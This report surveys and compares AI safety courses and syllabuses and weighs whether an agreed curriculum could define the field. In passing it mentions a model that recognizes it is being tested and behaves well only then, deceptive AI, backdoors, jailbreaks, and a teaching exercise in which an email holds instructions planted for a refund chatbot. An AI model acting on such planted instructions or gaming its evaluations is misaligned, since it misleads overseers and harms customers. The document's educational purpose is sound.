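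How quickly material goes out of date also matters. The discrete mathematics of 1968 is still correct, and teachers can reuse most of it. Advice on testing software changed enough within a few years that parts of SWEBOK looked old before it was finished. Artificial intelligence contains both kinds of material. A committee can safely require search methods or probability, but a detailed list of current models would soon need replacing. Broad headings avoid this problem because they let teachers choose the examples.

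The list's purpose seems to have mattered more than the number of rival authors. Cybersecurity has had at least four sets of authors, and two of them share the same eight areas. Software engineering had only two main societies, but they split when it became possible that one of the lists might be used to decide who could practise. Four years later they published a joint curriculum, which universities did not have to follow.

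## What do AI safety courses teach, and how far do they agree?

Roger Grosse taught a course on AI alignment at the University of Toronto in winter 2024, according to the university's *Past Courses* page. Alignment, a large part of AI safety, is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. In *About This Course*, Grosse wrote that, as far as he knew, major universities had offered alignment as a regular course only four times before, three of them in the previous six months. He added that many of the founding ideas were scattered across the internet, and that most of the topics he planned to lecture on had never been part of such a course.

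Universities, student groups and charities have written many more courses since. Most teach the same few technical topics, but their authors disagree about whether ethics, deliberate misuse and the theory of rational choice belong to the subject.

### Courses outside universities

BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit, has taught far more people than any of the university courses described here. According to its *About us* page, BlueDot Impact grew out of reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021, ran its first AI safety course for 400 participants in 2022, and had trained more than 10,000 people by 2026. That total includes people who took its courses on AI governance and biosecurity.

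The original course was called AGI Safety Fundamentals. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a single system that can act competently in a broad range of subjects. In early 2023 BlueDot Impact ran the course as eight weeks of reading and small-group discussion, at about four hours a week, followed by a four-week project. Later that year it renamed the website AI Safety Fundamentals (BlueDot Impact, 2023).

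The current course, BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, is free and takes 30 hours, spread over six days or six weeks. Participants read and write for two to three hours before each online discussion. They study five main subjects:

- **alignment training**, especially reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to produce answers that people prefer
- **interpretability**, working out what happens inside a model
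- **evaluations and red-teaming**, testing what a model can do and how it behaves, sometimes by attacking it
- **AI control**, limiting the damage a model could do even if it were trying to cause harm
- **scalable oversight**, finding ways for people to supervise systems that are better than they are at a task

BlueDot also introduces promising participants to employers and gives some of them grants. It calls this "a talent pipeline, not just a course". Being a pipeline to employers gives it a reason to teach whatever laboratories are working on now.

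Two smaller programmes teach full-time, mostly in London. One of them, ARENA, trains people for engineering work in AI safety research. Its course in January and February had 29 participants (ARENA, 2026). The next course ran from 25 May to 26 June. The timetable has an optional week on neural networks, a week each on interpretability, reinforcement learning and evaluations, and a final week for projects (ARENA, 2026).

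The Iliad Intensive is for people with a strong background in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. Iliad (2026) published the materials from its April course, which about twenty contributors helped develop. The course lasted four weeks, with a new module each day, and Iliad accepted 16 of 40 applicants. Iliad gives each participant $5,000 towards travel and housing.

One of Iliad's modules covers RLHF, which other courses treat more briefly. RLHF depends on people comparing pairs of answers. Students study a proof that the method leads to the right objective if people are "Boltzmann rational", which means that they choose the better answer more often the larger its advantage is. If two answers are worth *a* and *b* to someone, a simple version of this rule gives the probability of choosing the first as eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ). When the first answer is worth one unit more, the person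 chooses it about 73% of the time. A developer who sees enough choices can therefore infer the differences in value and train a model on them. Students then examine how real people depart from the rule. For example, someone who cannot follow a long technical answer may prefer one that only looks correct, and the model will be trained on that mistake.

### Textbooks and university courses

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote the broadest of the textbooks, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024). It treats AI safety as a problem for society as well as for machine learning. Only one of its eight chapters, on the safety of single AI systems, deals mainly with the kind of technical work that BlueDot teaches. The others cover catastrophic risks, the basics of AI, safety engineering, complex systems, ethics, collective action and governance.

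The safety engineering chapter uses ideas from older industries, such as "nines of reliability". A system that works 99.9% of the time has three nines, and adding a fourth cuts its failure rate from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. Hendrycks also produced a free online course that shortens and updates the book.

The French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA has written another textbook, the AI Safety Atlas, which covers alignment and governance, according to the directory *Self-study*.

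University courses vary widely in what they ask of students. Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025) met weekly that autumn under Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who also works at OpenAI. In *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), Barak told students at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that to apply, they had to reproduce a result on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts behaving badly on unrelated questions. Once enrolled, students reproduced a published paper with a small change of their own, then wrote a research paper and presented a poster, according to *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* by Roy Rinberg, the head teaching assistant.

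Peter Henderson's 2025 Princeton seminar, *COS 598A*, based 35% of the grade on debates. In each debate, one student presented a research paper, two argued against it and two defended it. The audience scored the paper before and after.

Oxford's *AI Safety and Alignment* (2025) lasted five days in October, with four mornings of lectures, four afternoons of lab work and a day of guest speakers. Stanford's CS120 (2024) had weekly quizzes, a final project and peer review. The University of Tübingen's *AI Safety* (2026), a course for master's students, had a weekly lecture and exercises from April to July. *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), a reading course run by members of the MIT student group MAIA, sets no work outside its weekly meetings.

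Two courses approach the subject through mathematics. Lionel Levine has taught one at Cornell. In *Math (education) for AI safety* (2023), he pointed out that many mathematics students will become AI engineers, and asked how teachers could encourage them to think seriously about the ethics of the work. Yevgeny Liokumovich is teaching the other, the Fields Institute's *Mathematics for AI Safety* (2026), in Toronto from September to December. It has 60 places and students can attend online, so several universities can share it. He wants each student to finish with a research project that contributes something new.

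### Eight syllabuses compared

The following table compares seven courses and Hendrycks's textbook, using these rules:

- **Title:** the title of a session, module, chapter or section names the topic or one of its standard problems.
- **Listed:** the topic appears only in a description, reading, exercise or appendix.
- **No:** the published outline does not mention the topic, although the teacher may have discussed it in class.

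"Alignment" includes training on human preferences. "Robustness" is a model's ability to withstand inputs designed to make it misbehave, such as jailbreak prompts that get around its safety training. "Misuse" means deliberately using AI to cause harm. "Decision theory" is the study of how a rational agent should choose.

| Syllabus | Alignment | Robustness | Interpretability | Evaluation | Misuse | Governance | Ethics and fairness | Decision theory |
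|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford CS120, 2024 | Title | Title | Title | Title | No | Title | Title | No |
| Hendrycks, 2024 | Title | Title | Listed | No | Title | Title | Title | Listed |
| Princeton, spring 2025 | Title | Title | Title | Title | Title | Title | Listed | No |
| Harvard, autumn 2025 | Title | Title | Title | Listed | Title | Listed | No | No |
| Oxford, October 2025 | Title | No | Title | Title | Listed | Listed | No | No |
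| Iliad, April 2026 | Title | No | Title | No | No | Listed | No | Listed |
| MAIA, summer 2026 | Title | No | Title | Title | Listed | Title | No | No |
| Fields Institute, autumn 2026 | Title | Title | Title | Listed | No | No | No | Title |
| **Outlines that include it** | 8 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 3 |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. Harvard's session on military and surveillance uses counts here as misuse, although governments would dispute the word. Stanford's guest lecture on sequential decisions in safety-critical systems does not count as decision theory, because it covered an engineering application. Backdoors, hidden triggers planted in a model, do not count as robustness. If they did, Iliad and Oxford would qualify, and the number of outlines covering robustness would rise from five to seven.

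All eight outlines include alignment and interpretability. Governance is the next most common topic, but it is often a small part of the course. Iliad covers it briefly in a module on how laboratories align their models. Harvard's published notes on regulation and audits appear under a session called "Emotional Reliance and Persuasion", perhaps because the course plan changed.

The courses agree less than the table suggests, because their students do very different things under the same heading. MAIA's students discuss RLHF in a meeting that also covers other topics. Oxford's students spent an afternoon in a laboratory session on RLHF and a related method, and Iliad's students work through the conditions under which RLHF succeeds. Only Iliad's students would be ready to judge a new mathematical argument about RLHF, though they might be slower than Oxford's to get the code running.

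### Where teachers draw the line

Ethics and fairness appear in only three of the eight outlines. Hendrycks gives them a chapter that includes law, wellbeing and moral uncertainty. The Stanford syllabus points out that much recent writing on existential risk comes from "white male residents of high income countries", and its teachers chose readings by a broader range of scholars.

Another Stanford course, *MS&E338 Aligning Superintelligence*, excludes much of this material. It is about making an AI much smarter than people act as its operator intends. The course description rules out misuse, bias, misinformation, conflicts between people's preferences, the organization of society after superintelligence, and the moral status of such a system. It treats misuse as a separate problem of misalignment between humans. The two Stanford courses therefore share the alignment problem and little else.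 The list of exclusions marks the limits of the subject, as the 1968 committee's "related areas" did, except that nobody has arranged for another department to teach the excluded topics.

Grosse made a similar distinction in Toronto but explained it more fully. He thought privacy, unfair decisions and misinformation deserved serious research, but saw them as direct results of what people had designed AI to do. General systems that act on their own might also cause harm where nobody had thought to check. Roughly the first half of his course covered idealized models of powerful AI, such as a planner that always finds the best action. No such system exists, but researchers can prove how it would behave and then test which conclusions still hold when they change the assumptions.

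Decision theory is taught mainly in this mathematical tradition. The Fields Institute spends a week on agency and decision theory, and Iliad covers two recent theories of rational choice. Hendrycks includes an appendix on utility functions, which assign a number to each outcome based on how much an agent prefers it. None of the other five outlines covers the subject.

Even people inside the mathematical tradition disagree about what to teach. Iliad's materials include an argument about an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it starts with B, it will pay a little to swap B for A, then A for C, then C for B, and end up with B again and less money. According to the materials, any agent that reliably avoids such losses must behave as if it had a consistent utility function. A reader who had published a criticism of this argument commented that they were surprised to see it in the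 course with no reference to their objection. The example shows that an agent with circular preferences can lose money, but the reader disputed the much stronger conclusion about every agent that avoids such losses.

Other courses follow a security tradition. *Trustworthy AI* (2025) began with threats to AI systems, devoted a class to the definitions of security, safety, privacy and trustworthiness, and then covered adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model.

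In *Beyond Prompting*, Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen (2026) also compared courses before designing one in Japan. They found that the courses they sampled from Stanford, Princeton, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon taught how AI systems work, then safety concepts, then some form of evaluation. The Japanese courses focused more on ethics and general knowledge of AI. One at the University of Tokyo, for instance, covered AI and social justice and ended with a paper of five to ten pages. They called their survey illustrative, and some of their ratings are hard to follow. For example, they rated technical practice in a Princeton seminar as "limited", but also wrote that its students did coding projects based on safety papers.

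### Who borrows from whom

Several of these courses share material. Liokumovich's reading list includes Iliad's materials, Hendrycks's book, and lecture notes by Grosse, Levine and Barak. Iliad takes its programming exercises on reinforcement learning from ARENA. According to an early ARENA report, ARENA's curriculum combined one by Jacob Hilton with a training course by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. A student in Toronto may therefore be using material that several other programmes have already used.

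Some courses borrow less openly. The syllabus of IIT Kharagpur (2026), an engineering university in India, includes "AI Vulnerabilities: Robustness and Adversaries", the exact title of a 2024 Stanford lecture, which is probably where the teachers got it. They added topics that few of the other courses mention, such as watermarking AI output and making a model forget part of its training.

Groups also change syllabuses. The Groningen group AISIG taught AI Safety Fundamentals to more than 40 students over two years, then switched in 2024–25 to the course based on Hendrycks's book. According to AISIG's *Courses*, the new course also covered malicious use, accidents and society's dependence on AI.

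Barak asked the public for advice before he wrote his syllabus. In *Call for suggestions*, he said he wanted to cover many ways AI could go wrong, including bias, and to learn from fields such as aviation and drug safety. He admitted that some of his aims conflicted. His final schedule had a lecture that drew on software security but no session on bias.

The same speakers also appear in several courses. Barak spoke to Henderson's class at Princeton six months before his own course began. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Anthropic, lectured at Princeton and Harvard, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind spoke at both Oxford and Harvard that autumn. Curriculum 68 also came from a circle of people who knew one another, but most of them were academics. Of the ten guest lecturers named on Harvard's schedule, eight worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and the other two worked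 for AI safety organizations.

More universities may soon copy Harvard's course. Rinberg published the course's assignments, along with advice for anyone who wanted to run something similar. A grantmaker replied by inviting university staff and graduate students to get in touch, and said the funder might help with administrative costs.

### A shared syllabus for law schools

The closest thing to a committee's curriculum comes from law. *A template syllabus*, coordinated by the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, outlines a 16-week course on AI risks. Frazier wrote that dozens of people had developed it, though he also referred to "several" contributors. The contributors had mainly law students in mind but wanted teachers in other subjects to be able to use it.

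Students first read about catastrophes AI might cause, then study particular threats and the legal tools for reducing them. For a project worth 60% of the marks, each student picks a risk, reviews the research on it, writes a memo to an official who could act, and has ten minutes to present the proposal. For at least two threats, students must also identify who could affect the risk, what they could do, and which laws would help or hinder them.

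Like Curriculum 68, the syllabus probably includes more than fits into a semester, and its contributors expected teachers to cut it. They gave up more control than Curriculum 68's writers did, because the syllabus is on a platform where teachers can copy it, change it and publish their own versions, and Frazier asked teachers to do so. He also planned a mailing list for teachers to share readings, but it had not started when he wrote.

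Unlike the ACM's, the syllabus is not backed by a professional society and does not separate core from optional material. Frazier did not explain how the contributors settled disagreements. Iliad's materials also have many contributors, but each module has its own authors, so contributors could often work without having to agree.

### What students learn

Very few teachers have tried to measure what their students learned. The most detailed published attempt is by Tan and colleagues, who taught a seven-week graduate course at a private science and engineering university in Japan in 2024. The 35 students met once a week for three and a half hours. They studied machine learning, then generative models, then alignment, and did no programming. For the final project, each group chose a topic, identified who might be harmed, and planned how to test for and reduce the risk.

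The university sent all 35 students an anonymous questionnaire at the end, and 19 replied. On each of three questions, about the basics of machine learning, the uses of AI, and reasoning about ethics and safety, 16 of the 19 said they had at least "somewhat" achieved the aim. Two said they had not achieved it at all.

The result is weaker than it sounds because 16 students did not reply. The true share could be anywhere from 46%, if none of them would have agreed, to 91%, if all of them would have. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that satisfied students may have been more likely to answer. They did not test students before and after the course, and nobody graded the final reports blind. The survey therefore shows that some students felt they had learned something, but it can't be used to compare this course with another. One group's project became a workshop paper at a leading machine learning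 conference, but that group might have done well on any course.

The complaints are more useful for planning a course. Some students wanted coding or short demonstrations, and some thought there were too many guest lectures. Tan and colleagues decided to add five-to-eight-minute demonstrations and an introduction for students new to machine learning.

Harvard's official evaluation has more replies but similar limits. Of 65 students, 44 responded and 35 rated the course overall, giving it an average of 4.43 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for the department (Harvard, 2025). Students rated the feedback on their work at 3.59, slightly below the department's average. They had completed an assignment to apply for the course, so they were probably keener than most.

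One student objected mainly that the course took "current industry work on AI safety as gospel" and left too little time to question the guest speakers. The student also thought that recording nearly every class for YouTube discouraged controversial discussion. In a separate survey, answered by 21 students, Rinberg found a fairly strong wish for more critical discussion. The choice of speakers makes the student's complaint plausible. Henderson's debates at Princeton would have partly addressed it, because students there had to argue against papers for a grade.

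Other Harvard students wanted more technical depth. Barak had required proficiency with proofs, probability and information theory, but one student wrote that the course "doesn't use any real math".

Organizations outside universities mostly report attendance, projects and satisfaction. BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment June 2024 retro* reports that half of the participants completed a project, up from 36% in the previous course. BlueDot judged 56% of the submitted projects to be high-quality, up from 42%, while attendance at the eighth session fell from 71% to 67%. ARENA's participants rated their winter course 9.7 out of 10 for enjoyment. Iliad reported that most participants liked its course, but that the teaching was uneven and not everyone was convinced by the choice of topics.

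BlueDot also lists the laboratories and government bodies where its former students work. Many of these students were already looking for such jobs, so the list is weak evidence that the course helped.

Harvard's assignments suggest a better way to measure learning. Rinberg thought reproducing a published paper's main figure was hard enough to require understanding and easy for staff to check. Teachers at two universities could have students reproduce the same figure before and after their courses, then compare the results. They would need to choose the paper carefully, because Rinberg expected AI tools might eventually make the exercise too easy.

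### How fast the content changes

The published outlines for the spring edition of MAIA's reading course, *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), and for the summer edition each list nine units. Seven units have identical titles and descriptions in both editions. The organizers renamed another from "Transformative AI and Current Trajectory" to "Trends & Timelines" without changing its description.

Only the unit on interpretability and evaluations has new content:

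| Spring 2026 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|
| Attribution graphs | Attribution graphs |
| Linear probes | Linear probes |
| Capability and propensity evaluations | Natural language autoencoders |
| Alignment auditing | Evaluation awareness |
| | Detecting deceptive AI |

The organizers kept linear probes, which are simple tests for whether a model's internal activity contains a particular piece of information, and attribution graphs, which trace how parts of a model contribute to an answer. They replaced general headings on testing with narrower problems, such as evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. A model with this ability might behave well only during the test.

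The broad headings were quite stable, but half of the original topics in one unit disappeared within months. The true turnover may be higher, because the organizers could have changed the readings under the other headings without changing the descriptions.

Between its winter and summer courses in 2026, ARENA added new interpretability methods, a chapter on alignment science, and material on training models with rewards that a computer can check. One Harvard student reported that Barak sometimes assigned papers published the same week as the class. That kept the course current, but another student complained that readings arrived late.

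BlueDot has changed where its AI alignment course starts, as well as the details. A participant's notes, *My notes from the AI Alignment Course by BlueDot Impact*, list the weeks of an older and a newer edition. The older edition began with AGI, then covered badly specified rewards and instrumental convergence, the argument that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as power. The newer edition began with the years ahead and a definition of AI safety, then spent a week each on training on feedback, scalable oversight, interpretability and technical governance.

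Some course changes were unrelated to research. BlueDot Impact's *June 2024 alignment course updates* (2024) explains that staff dropped an introductory week on machine learning because participants kept confusing it with their first meeting.

The mathematical courses should go out of date more slowly. Iliad's students prove results about reinforcement learning that will remain correct, and Iliad (2026) could teach these results again in the later courses it announced for August, September and November. Whether the results stay useful depends on how developers build future AI systems. Liokumovich teaches similar material, but he warned his students that each week's contents might change.

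## Could an agreed syllabus define AI safety as a field?

A syllabus can define a field in at least three ways. It can set out a core that everyone should know, give teachers and students something to work from, or help people decide who belongs to the field. Curriculum 68 did a little of each. An agreed AI safety syllabus might do one of these well and another badly, so each needs a separate assessment.

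Very few people have argued in print for or against a common AI safety syllabus. Frazier and his contributors came closest with their law course, and they encouraged teachers to change it. Other writers have argued about related questions, such as whether the field needs a textbook, where its boundaries lie, and whether it has cut itself off from universities. Much of the case on either side is therefore inferred from those arguments.

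### Naming a common core

Tan and colleagues saw a shared vocabulary and a basic habit of testing as among the first things to teach, because many students use generative AI long before they hear of AI safety. Hendrycks wrote his textbook partly to pull together scattered knowledge and make the main ideas more precise. Neither called for a single syllabus, but a vocabulary is useful only if other people use it the same way. "Robustness", for example, can mean that a model withstands deliberate attacks or that it copes with noisy data. A student who has learned only the first meaning may misjudge a paper about the second.

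A published core would also help academics in other subjects see what AI safety researchers claim to know. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, describes complaints about newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the calculations inside a model. Researchers who study language processing said the newcomers took little part in mainstream academic venues and tended to reinvent existing methods. If a core listed the main results and where they came from, these critics could at least point to what was missing.

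People in the field disagree about some of its basic concepts. In *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*, Einarsson, Azzo and Hammond call safety in AI "a nebulous concept" and argue that researchers must define it before they can build a science of it. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked 17 AI safety experts how they expected events to unfold. Many thought the main threat was a takeover by AI systems with the wrong aims, but the interviewer met more opposition to such standard views than expected. Seventeen people can't represent the whole field, but their disagreement shows how a syllabus based on its best-known readings could give outsiders a false impression of agreement.

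A core could also make one group's assumptions look like settled knowledge. MAIA's spring 2026 reading course has one unit on outer alignment and another on inner alignment. Outer alignment concerns whether the objective that developers train a system on matches what they want. Inner alignment concerns whether the trained system pursues that objective or has learned a different one. The distinction is useful to a student who expects AI systems to have goals of their own, but much less useful to one investigating why hiring software rejects qualified women. A compulsory core that began with these terms would teach both students to think of AI as pursuing goals.

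*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) identifies four routes by which the field's ideas spread: online communities, including career advice and web forums; AI forecasting; research papers; and prize competitions. In describing the work, Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, refers to a culture that "fuses their moral convictions and knowledge claims". An official syllabus could become a fifth route, and students might question it less than a prize competition because it would look more neutral.

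The field may also change too fast for an agreed syllabus to keep up. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research organization Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months in the field is like three years elsewhere. Three months is about the shortest time a conference takes to publish a paper, and the ACM's committee spent more than two and a half years on Curriculum 68 after receiving its main grant. Interpretability illustrates the risk. All eight outlines compared earlier include it, so a committee that counted topics would have made it compulsory. Yet Hendrycks has called the surge of interest in its mechanistic branch "misguided", and Google DeepMind has pulled back from some of its own work on it.

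A committee could avoid much of this trouble by specifying problems and skills and leaving the methods to teachers. Tan and colleagues wanted students to recognize common failures, plan simple tests for them and propose fixes. Suppose a company's chatbot can read customers' emails and issue refunds. A student should notice that an email might contain instructions meant for the chatbot, write some test emails, and suggest that a person approve large refunds. Teachers could reuse the exercise with next year's model and would not have to agree about the chance of a catastrophe.

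A core of this kind is probably achievable now. It would leave out most arguments about what much more capable systems might do. Many people entered the field because of those arguments, and some of them would not accept the core as a definition of their subject.

### Supplying material

Teachers can use a syllabus that nobody else has agreed to. A contributor to the ACM's 2008 report told Dziallas and Fincher that in computing's early days "people really needed some help figuring out what to do". Frazier's *A template syllabus* offers this kind of help in law. He assumed that students would start with no knowledge of AI and admitted that their professors were still learning too. He hoped the syllabus would create a group of scholars who taught the subject, draw more young professionals into AI safety and lead to more legal research.

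Lecturers already help one another informally. When Barak posted his *Call for suggestions*, someone who had taught a similar course at Princeton offered to share the slides. Someone else suggested teaching the known obstacles to safe AI, meaning problems that any successful approach would have to overcome.

A reading list alone does not prepare a non-specialist to teach AI safety. *Failure modes of teaching AI safety*, by a teacher about to give a course for the fourth time, warns that students may decide alignment is a lost cause if they hear only how hard it is. It advises spending time on the work already under way and on what students could contribute. A new lecturer would benefit from advice like this, along with worked exercises and examples of good student projects. People can write these materials before they agree on what belongs to the field.

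The main worry about an agreed syllabus is who pays the people who write it. In *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, Barak (2025) acknowledged that teaching at Harvard while working on OpenAI's alignment team was a potential conflict of interest. He found it easier to get speakers from OpenAI and knew its methods best. He had also booked speakers from other companies and independent research groups, but was not yet sure how well he was handling the conflict.

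Private donors also play a large role. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. A small circle of donors with similar views funds many of the programmes that train researchers. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is also its own main funder, which, if anything, makes the criticism more credible.

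Companies can also influence a course without paying for it, because lecturers can assign only the company research that gets published. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to pass. Even a committee of entirely independent academics would have to work from the research that passed such reviews.

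None of this proves that the existing courses are biased. IBM hosted some of the 1968 committee's writing sessions, yet Curriculum 68 gave little room to the commercial data processing that IBM's customers did. But students can compare courses when there are many, and a single agreed syllabus would remove that check, so its authors would need to disclose their funding and include people who disagree with the main donors. Several competing sets of notes seem a better source of material than one official set.

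### Deciding who belongs

An employer could learn something from a certificate if they knew what the course contained. At present, employers often rely on knowing candidates personally. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently chosen people for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take on someone he knew because he had to vet strangers. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, once listed the reasons researchers outside universities gave for not publishing in the usual places, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

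The field is concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, so a talented student in Nairobi or São Paulo has little chance of meeting the right people socially. This is a good argument for some kind of public qualification, but a certificate shows only that someone completed a course. An employer could learn more from a project that others can check, such as the reproduced papers that Harvard's students submitted.

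A membership test would also exclude people. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that the boundaries of a field affect what researchers read, whom they work with, and which experts governments consult. They imagine two papers that describe similar experiments on current models, but only the first presents its results as a step towards preventing a future catastrophe. If AI safety means preventing future catastrophes, only the first counts as AI safety research, although the experiments are equally informative. They call this gatekeeping and think it makes the field less effective.

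Deciding who belongs in the field is the worst of the three uses for a syllabus. A syllabus used as an entrance requirement would treat people the way this definition treats papers. Someone who had spent ten years testing medical software might fail for not knowing the term "inner alignment". The ACM left the SWEBOK project when a list of knowledge became tied to licensing, and an AI safety committee would have even less agreement to rely on.

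### The dispute over scope

How wide AI safety should be is the hardest test for any committee. Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three definitions:

- **The Safety Conception:** AI safety is all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems.
- **The Catastrophic Conception:** it is only or mainly about catastrophic harm from future systems.
- **The Engineering Conception:** it is a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies hazards in things like aircraft and estimates how likely they are.

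Applied to five possible topics for a course, the definitions give roughly these answers:

| Topic | Safety | Catastrophic | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in today's hiring software | Yes | No | Only with engineering methods |
| Detecting unusual inputs to a model | Yes | Only if linked to future catastrophe | Yes |
| Whether intelligent agents would seek power | Yes | Yes | No |
| Licensing rules for large models | Yes | If aimed at catastrophe | No |
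| Whether those who control AI have legitimate authority | Mostly no | No | No |

Harding and Kirk-Giannini favour the Safety Conception because it explains why such different research belongs together and would do most to reduce harm. They point out that a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from. Someone who studies only one problem may miss a remedy that works for both. They want researchers on both kinds of harm to publish in the same places, and think AI companies should not have separate ethics and safety teams.

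Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue convincingly that the work belongs together. Their argument about reducing harm is weaker, because they compare an ideal version of the broad field with restricted versions of the others. They assume that people in the broad field choose projects solely by how much harm each should prevent, but no definition can make funders do that. A supporter of the Catastrophic Conception could reply that a separate field protects speculative work, which might otherwise lose out to problems with visible victims. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that work on catastrophes would still get priority if it deserved it. But the two sides disagree largely about how to judge what deserves priority, and a wider definition does not settle that.

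Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, also want a broad field. They argue that tying AI safety closely to existential risk may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn people who doubt the predicted risk against safety measures in general. To find out what researchers had studied, they searched two academic databases, added papers they found through influential works, and narrowed almost 2,800 results to 383. The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data, while the smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour and included the few papers directly about existential risk.

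The search method explains part of this result. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for papers on AI that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", so they were bound to find a lot of work on robustness. They kept only papers with a clear concern for safe AI, but the people who wrote them may never have thought of themselves as AI safety researchers. The review also left out online forums and most papers that had not been peer reviewed, where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place, and its search ended in November 2023. It is good evidence that a broad syllabus would have plenty of research to draw on, but weaker evidence about what the people who call their work AI safety do.

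### Ethics and safety compared

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh later compared the two research communities directly in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026). They collected 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 on AI safety. One of the two researchers then sorted all the papers by the risks and remedies mentioned in their titles and abstracts.

The ethics and safety papers each had clear gaps. Ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects in designing or judging it, a practice almost absent from the safety papers. Safety researchers check the reasoning a model writes before its answer, which the ethics papers did not examine. Only the ethics papers had much discussion of how algorithms manage workers or of people's ability to challenge an automated decision.

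But they also identified seven kinds of risk that both groups study:

- systems that nobody can explain
- badly specified systems
- unreliable benchmarks
- weak governance
- lack of openness about data
- data that changes after training
- malicious use

Even when ethics and safety researchers study the same problem, they often have different purposes. When a bank's model refuses a loan, an ethics researcher may want an explanation that helps the applicant appeal, while a safety researcher is more likely to want one that helps the developer prevent the next error. Safety papers have become more like ethics papers, although Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making all papers sound alike.

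Some critics do not want a common field. In a 2023 essay, the linguist Emily Bender objected to talk of a "schism" between AI ethics and AI safety, calling it ahistorical. A schism would mean the two had once been a single community. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces the fear of machines escaping human control to a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. In that tradition, the danger comes from the machine itself, regardless of how people use it. Someone who thinks the danger lies mainly with the companies and governments that use AI would object to a syllabus that started from Wiener's fear, even if one week of the course covered bias well.

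Other critics want to change what "AI safety" means. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) contains the proceedings of a meeting on openness and safety that Columbia University organized with Mozilla. Its twenty authors included people from Mozilla, Hugging Face, Google DeepMind and Meta, and from the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the technology industry. A committee that wanted a broad syllabus could therefore find critics willing to take part, but they would expect to influence the whole course.

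### What a committee would have to leave out

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh divided the risks into 56 detailed categories for AI safety and 60 for AI ethics. A twelve-week course with three hours of teaching a week has 36 hours. If a lecturer divided that time equally among all 116 categories, each would get less than 19 minutes, and no time would be left to teach remedies.

A committee that followed most current AI safety courses would leave out participatory design, working conditions and environmental costs. If it adopted the Engineering Conception, it would leave out the arguments about whether advanced systems would seek power. Even the Safety Conception leaves out some questions of justice and legitimate authority, because they are not mainly about reducing harm. Barak called his own broad course a "tasting menu" and admitted that many of its topics deserved their own courses.

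The easiest compromise would be to add one week on ethics to eleven on alignment. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call this "compartmentalized coexistence", in which both groups share a venue but talk past each other. They would rather have people work on shared problems, and a committee could build a course that way by giving each of the seven shared risks a week, with readings from both communities. In the week on explanations, students could write one explanation for a rejected loan applicant and another for the model's developer, then discuss why they differ.

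That leaves five weeks for topics that mainly interest one side or the other, such as deceptive AI, decision theory, labour and the right to appeal. The committee would still have to argue over these, and some members would lose. Making the weeks optional would help but shrink the core. The 1968 committee could leave out business computing and expect other programmes to teach it, but few other departments would teach power-seeking AI if an AI safety committee left it out.

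### Conditions in 1968 and 2026

Curriculum 68 had advantages that an AI safety syllabus would lack, and a few difficulties that it would not face.

| Condition | Computer science, 1968 | AI safety, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing degrees | 40 called computer science in 1964–65, about 200 expected by 1968–69 | Mostly single courses inside other degrees |
| Professional body | The ACM, founded in 1947 | No single recognized body |
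| Public funding | A National Science Foundation grant for the curriculum itself | Governments support consensus reports, while private donors pay for much of the training |
| Demand for graduates | Employers and universities competed for scarce people | Training programmes have far more applicants than places |
| Stable results | Logic, graphs, data structures, numerical methods | Some mathematics and well-known types of failure |
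| Textbook market | Many planned courses, few suitable books | General textbooks, but no standard course |

The lack of AI safety degrees matters most. The ACM was writing for departments that had to hire staff and fill four years of teaching. An AI safety committee would mostly be writing for one lecturer with one course, who can ignore a recommendation without upsetting anyone. Muzny and colleagues counted 118 concentrations in AI at American universities, in addition to majors and minors, so there are plenty of places to put a safety course, but other people already control those degrees.

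Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh could not find a peer-reviewed conference devoted only to AI safety, and had to collect papers from individual researchers and 35 laboratories and other organizations. They mention the new International Association for Safe and Ethical AI as a place where both communities can meet. It might be a suitable sponsor for a broad syllabus, though people who want a narrow field might not accept its authority. The ACM, the IEEE Computer Society and AAAI have the experience to sponsor one and already write the AI part of the computer science curriculum.

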